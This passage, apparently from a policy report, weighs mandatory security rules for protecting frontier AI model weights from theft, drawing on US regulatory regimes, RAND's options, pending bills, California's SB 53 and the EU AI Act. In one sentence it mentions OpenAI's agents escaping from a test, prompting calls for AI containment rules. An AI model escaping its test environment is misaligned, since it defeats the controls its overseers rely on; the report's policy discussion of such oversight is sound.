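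The main argument against mandatory requirements is that developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their secrets, as well as the money and expertise to do it. This is more convincing for threats from criminals than from foreign spies, because defending against criminals costs much less. It is less convincing for suppliers, because their customers can suffer when security fails. When attackers tampered with LiteLLM, much of the harm fell on its customers, whose passwords the malware stole. Mitch and colleagues found that security rules in other industries were created for three reasons: to address such "weak links", to prevent catastrophes, and to protect sensitive personal or government data.

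### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied American regimes that set security rules for private organisations. (They count seven, but one of their tables lists the eight below.)

| What the regime protects | Who sets the rules, and how | Checks | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical plants | Government sets 18 goals; plants choose how to meet them | Officials review security plans and inspect sites | Fines, closure orders |
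| Nuclear plants | Government requires safeguards as a condition of a licence | Operators report problems, which guide inspections | Fines, loss of licence |
| Electric grid | Industry group writes standards; a federal regulator approves them | Audits | Fines |
| Health records | Government combines fixed rules with each organisation's own risk assessment | Random audits; investigations after breaches and complaints | Fines, prison for wilful violations |
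| Payment cards | Industry council writes 12 detailed requirements | Automated scans, outside assessors | Fines, loss of the right to take cards |
| Defence information | Government writes standards into contracts | Self-certification at first; now outside assessment for many contractors | Loss of contracts |
| Classified information | Government dictates detailed procedures | Company reports, government inspections | Loss of access, prison |
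| Cloud services for agencies | Government matches controls to the sensitivity of the data | Outside assessors, regular scans | Loss of approval |

The clearest lesson is that rules need independent checks. For years, the health department relied mostly on organisations' assessments of their own security. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own security, until audits in 2019 found that some required only a password to log in. AI companies' published security frameworks rely on much the same kind of self-assessment.

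Voluntary standards also worked poorly in the electricity industry. NERC, the industry group that wrote them, couldn't make companies comply, and some didn't. It asked Congress for the power to punish violators and got it in 2005.

However, Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the covered organisations are. They found evidence that independent checks uncover violations, but didn't measure how many thefts the rules prevent.

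### Do the objections hold up?

Critics of mandates say that rules quickly become outdated, and the chemical programme is evidence of this. A 2020 review found that the government had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade and that some plants considered it irrelevant. Rules that set a goal and let companies choose the method should last longer, but they require inspectors who can judge whether an unfamiliar method works.

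A second worry is that rules favour large companies. Small health care providers struggled with the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, but that also leaves weak suppliers unprotected.

Strict rules could also slow research and help foreign competitors. This is plausible because controls such as those in RAND's SL3 restrict how researchers work with model weights, but there is little evidence about the size of the effect. Mitch and colleagues treat it as a serious risk but do not measure it.

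Mandates may also reward paperwork. Security experts told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Inspectors can reduce this problem by trying to break into companies' systems.

The last objection is that mandates give the government too much power over a technology that many people depend on. But in June 2026 the government used export controls to take two leading models offline without a new mandate from Congress. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) looks for a course between inaction and such shutdowns. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June executive order for relying on broad discretion and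 seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A law with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal might limit officials more than the current arrangement.

### How the chemical rules would work for AI

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are a useful model because they dealt with non-state attackers who might steal or sabotage something dangerous. According to Mitch and colleagues, more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of the sites covered by the standards. Congress let the legal authority for the standards expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

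Under the programme, a plant that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it. If officials then judged the plant high-risk, it had to assess its weaknesses and write a plan for meeting the 18 goals, which included deterring theft, controlling access and securing computers. Officials reviewed the plan and inspected the site.

An AI developer would first register each model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The regulator would then test the model or review the company's own tests, and assign the model a risk level. One goal for a high-risk model might be that no attacker, even one with ten stolen logins, could steal a usable copy of the weights within a year.

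Companies could meet this goal in different ways. One might make researchers work in an isolated room, while another might let them use a protected server that sends each of them at most 1 gigabyte a month. The inspector would have to check the second company's arithmetic. If a thief could compress the model to 144 gigabytes, copying it with ten stolen logins would take a little over 14 months, so the plan would pass. With a limit of 2 gigabytes a month, copying it would take about seven months, and the plan would fail.

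The inspector would then hire a team to attempt the theft, because a sound plan doesn't show that the limit works. A company that failed would get a deadline for repairs, followed by fines and perhaps an order to stop using the model.

The comparison has limits. Nobody can measure a model's danger as simply as an inspector can weigh a tank of chlorine. A thief also needs only one forgotten copy of the weights, so the inspector has to look for copies the company doesn't know it has. And the government would need to update the goals far more often than it did for chemical plants.

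### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues propose a similar system as one of four options for AI. They don't recommend a single option, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI is and how far they trust market incentives.

| Option | Whom it covers | Security RAND expects | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
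| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Medium | Moderate |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Light |

The government-enforced version would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. It would include inspections, government break-in tests and protection for whistleblowers. Its high rating partly reflects a goal of stopping foreign states, which a rule aimed only at criminals wouldn't need to do.

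Industry certification might suit suppliers better than developers. Payment card companies can make shops meet security standards because shops want to take cards. Similarly, the big AI developers could refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, without waiting for Congress. This would rule out some promising start-ups that couldn't afford certification.

Experts in AI security haven't made mandates their first priority. The top ten priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected include sharing information about incidents and joint investment by government and industry, but no binding security rules. The list does include methods for auditing companies, which a mandate would need.

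### What the main proposals would require

According to Bullock's commentary in Lawfare, Trump administration officials discussed a mandatory scheme like the one for approving medicines before the president chose a voluntary programme in Executive Order 14409. Several proposals in Congress would go further than the order.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it would do about theft | Who would enforce it |
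| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above a computing threshold, with more duties for larger ones | Minimum requirements, audits and theft reports | Commerce Department, attorney general, participating states |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | AI contractors with defence deals of $100 million or more | Reports on security, access to weights and thefts | Defense Department |
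| American AI Security Act | Developers of powerful models | No known theft rules; requires testing before release | NSA does the testing |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above a computing threshold | Mainly requires testing before release | Energy Department |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most specific security duties. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by anyone. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements within 180 days, and an outside auditor would check each year that the company followed its framework. The bill doesn't specify how strong the security must be, so the minimum could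 fall anywhere from basic good practice to something like SL3.

All developers above the computing threshold would have to report theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours. Few, if any, of the known non-state attacks would clearly have had to be reported. The people who used Claude Mythos without permission ran the model but apparently never reached its weights. The intruder in OpenAI's staff forum took research information, LiteLLM and Mercor aren't frontier developers, and Meta trained the leaked LLaMA models with far less computing power than the threshold.

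That threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, may also become outdated because the under secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months or so, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁶ in 16 months, and soon after that a company could build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, recommends letting the under secretary lower the threshold instead.

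Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a company that skipped the $30 million measure for a year could be fined $365 million. The measure costs the company $10 million a year more than it saves, so skipping it would be cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3%.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could appeal to a court. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This power would be of little use after a theft, since stopping the developer from using a model doesn't affect the thief's copy.

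The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, addresses employees more directly. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that contractors would have to tell the Defense Department who can access their model weights, confirm that information at least every 90 days, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so a contractor could accurately report poor security practices and still comply.

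The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, mentions no provisions in the bill against theft. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also focuses on testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the compulsory programme that the Energy Department would run under the bill. The department could ask for model weights, which would create another copy to protect.

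None of the four bills seems likely to pass soon. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to revise it in September and add rules for containing AI models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Those rules would respond to the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test rather than to the threat of theft. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

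Some proposals outside Congress treat security more as a public duty. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Because their proposals are addressed to the president, they raise the question of how much a president can require without a new law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government sort models into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, and place independent examiners inside companies. These measures could cover theft, but the hazards the framework names are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

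### Is this regulatory capture?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another set of rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Risk assessments could cover theft, and evaluators might notice poor security, but most of the plan concerns what models can do.

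David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could benefit from rules it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't, and it already has many of the controls a security law might require.

One reply is that the rules can exempt smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties would apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion in three years, so they could hardly stop someone from founding a start-up. They might still discourage a growing company from spending that much. Another reply is that a rule can benefit both a company and the public, so Anthropic's support doesn't show that the rule is bad.

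The history of the electricity rules partly supports both sides. NERC, an industry group, asked for binding rules because voluntary ones weren't working. But a later federal review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover the best practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. This suggests using the industry's knowledge to write the rules but giving someone else the final say.

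### California and Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". This wording covers insiders, gangs and states. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would probably comply.

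SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Developers must report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury, and they usually have 15 days to do so. The FRONTIER Act would require earlier reports, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also override SB 53's rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A weak federal minimum could therefore leave California worse off in some respects, although the state's current rules on securing weights are easy to exceed.

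The European Union comes closer to a security standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to do this. Companies that sign it must list the attackers they are defending against, including insiders and outside non-state attackers. They must also adopt suitable protections, such as limits on access to weights, checks on staff and tests by security experts.

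An earlier draft of the code specified security at least equal to SL3. The final version leaves companies more freedom, which should help it last longer but makes it harder to enforce. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to, but they still have to comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is too recent for anyone to know whether the rules improve security.

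### Could the government supervise AI companies?

Supervising a few large AI companies would take far fewer people than supervising health care. The health department once had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies would be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so even a dozen inspectors could give each company close attention. It would be harder to find inspectors who understand AI security and will accept a government salary.

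The FRONTIER Act provides no money for this. Its registration fees would pay only for running the register, and the commerce secretary could dismiss its chief regulator at any time. *Congress moves at tech pace* also criticises the bill for giving the regulator no power to demand documents after an incident. The annual auditors would have access to a company's records, but the company would choose and pay them. The bill bans payments that depend on the audit's result, though an auditor that wants to keep a client may still be lenient.

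A law can make an oversight body harder to abolish. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order. Its 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft identified the company's failures, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board in January 2025, during another investigation. By contrast, Congress established the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by law. The commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates and stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant.

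Government agencies also have trouble protecting their own secrets. In testimony on Chinese technology theft, Lohn (2026) mentions the stolen personnel records of federal employees. The breach, disclosed in 2015, exposed background-check files on more than 21 million people. A programme that vetted AI researchers would create similar files, which criminals could use to choose whom to blackmail or bribe.

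In January 2024, attackers broke into the system that CISA's chemical programme used to collect plants' security plans and information about their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that data had been taken, but warned the plants that the attackers might have seen it.

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar collection of sensitive security details at the Commerce Department. A company could remove these details from its public framework but would have to send the department the full version. The bill requires the department to handle sensitive information securely, but it could fail to do so. It would be safer for inspectors to read the details on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.
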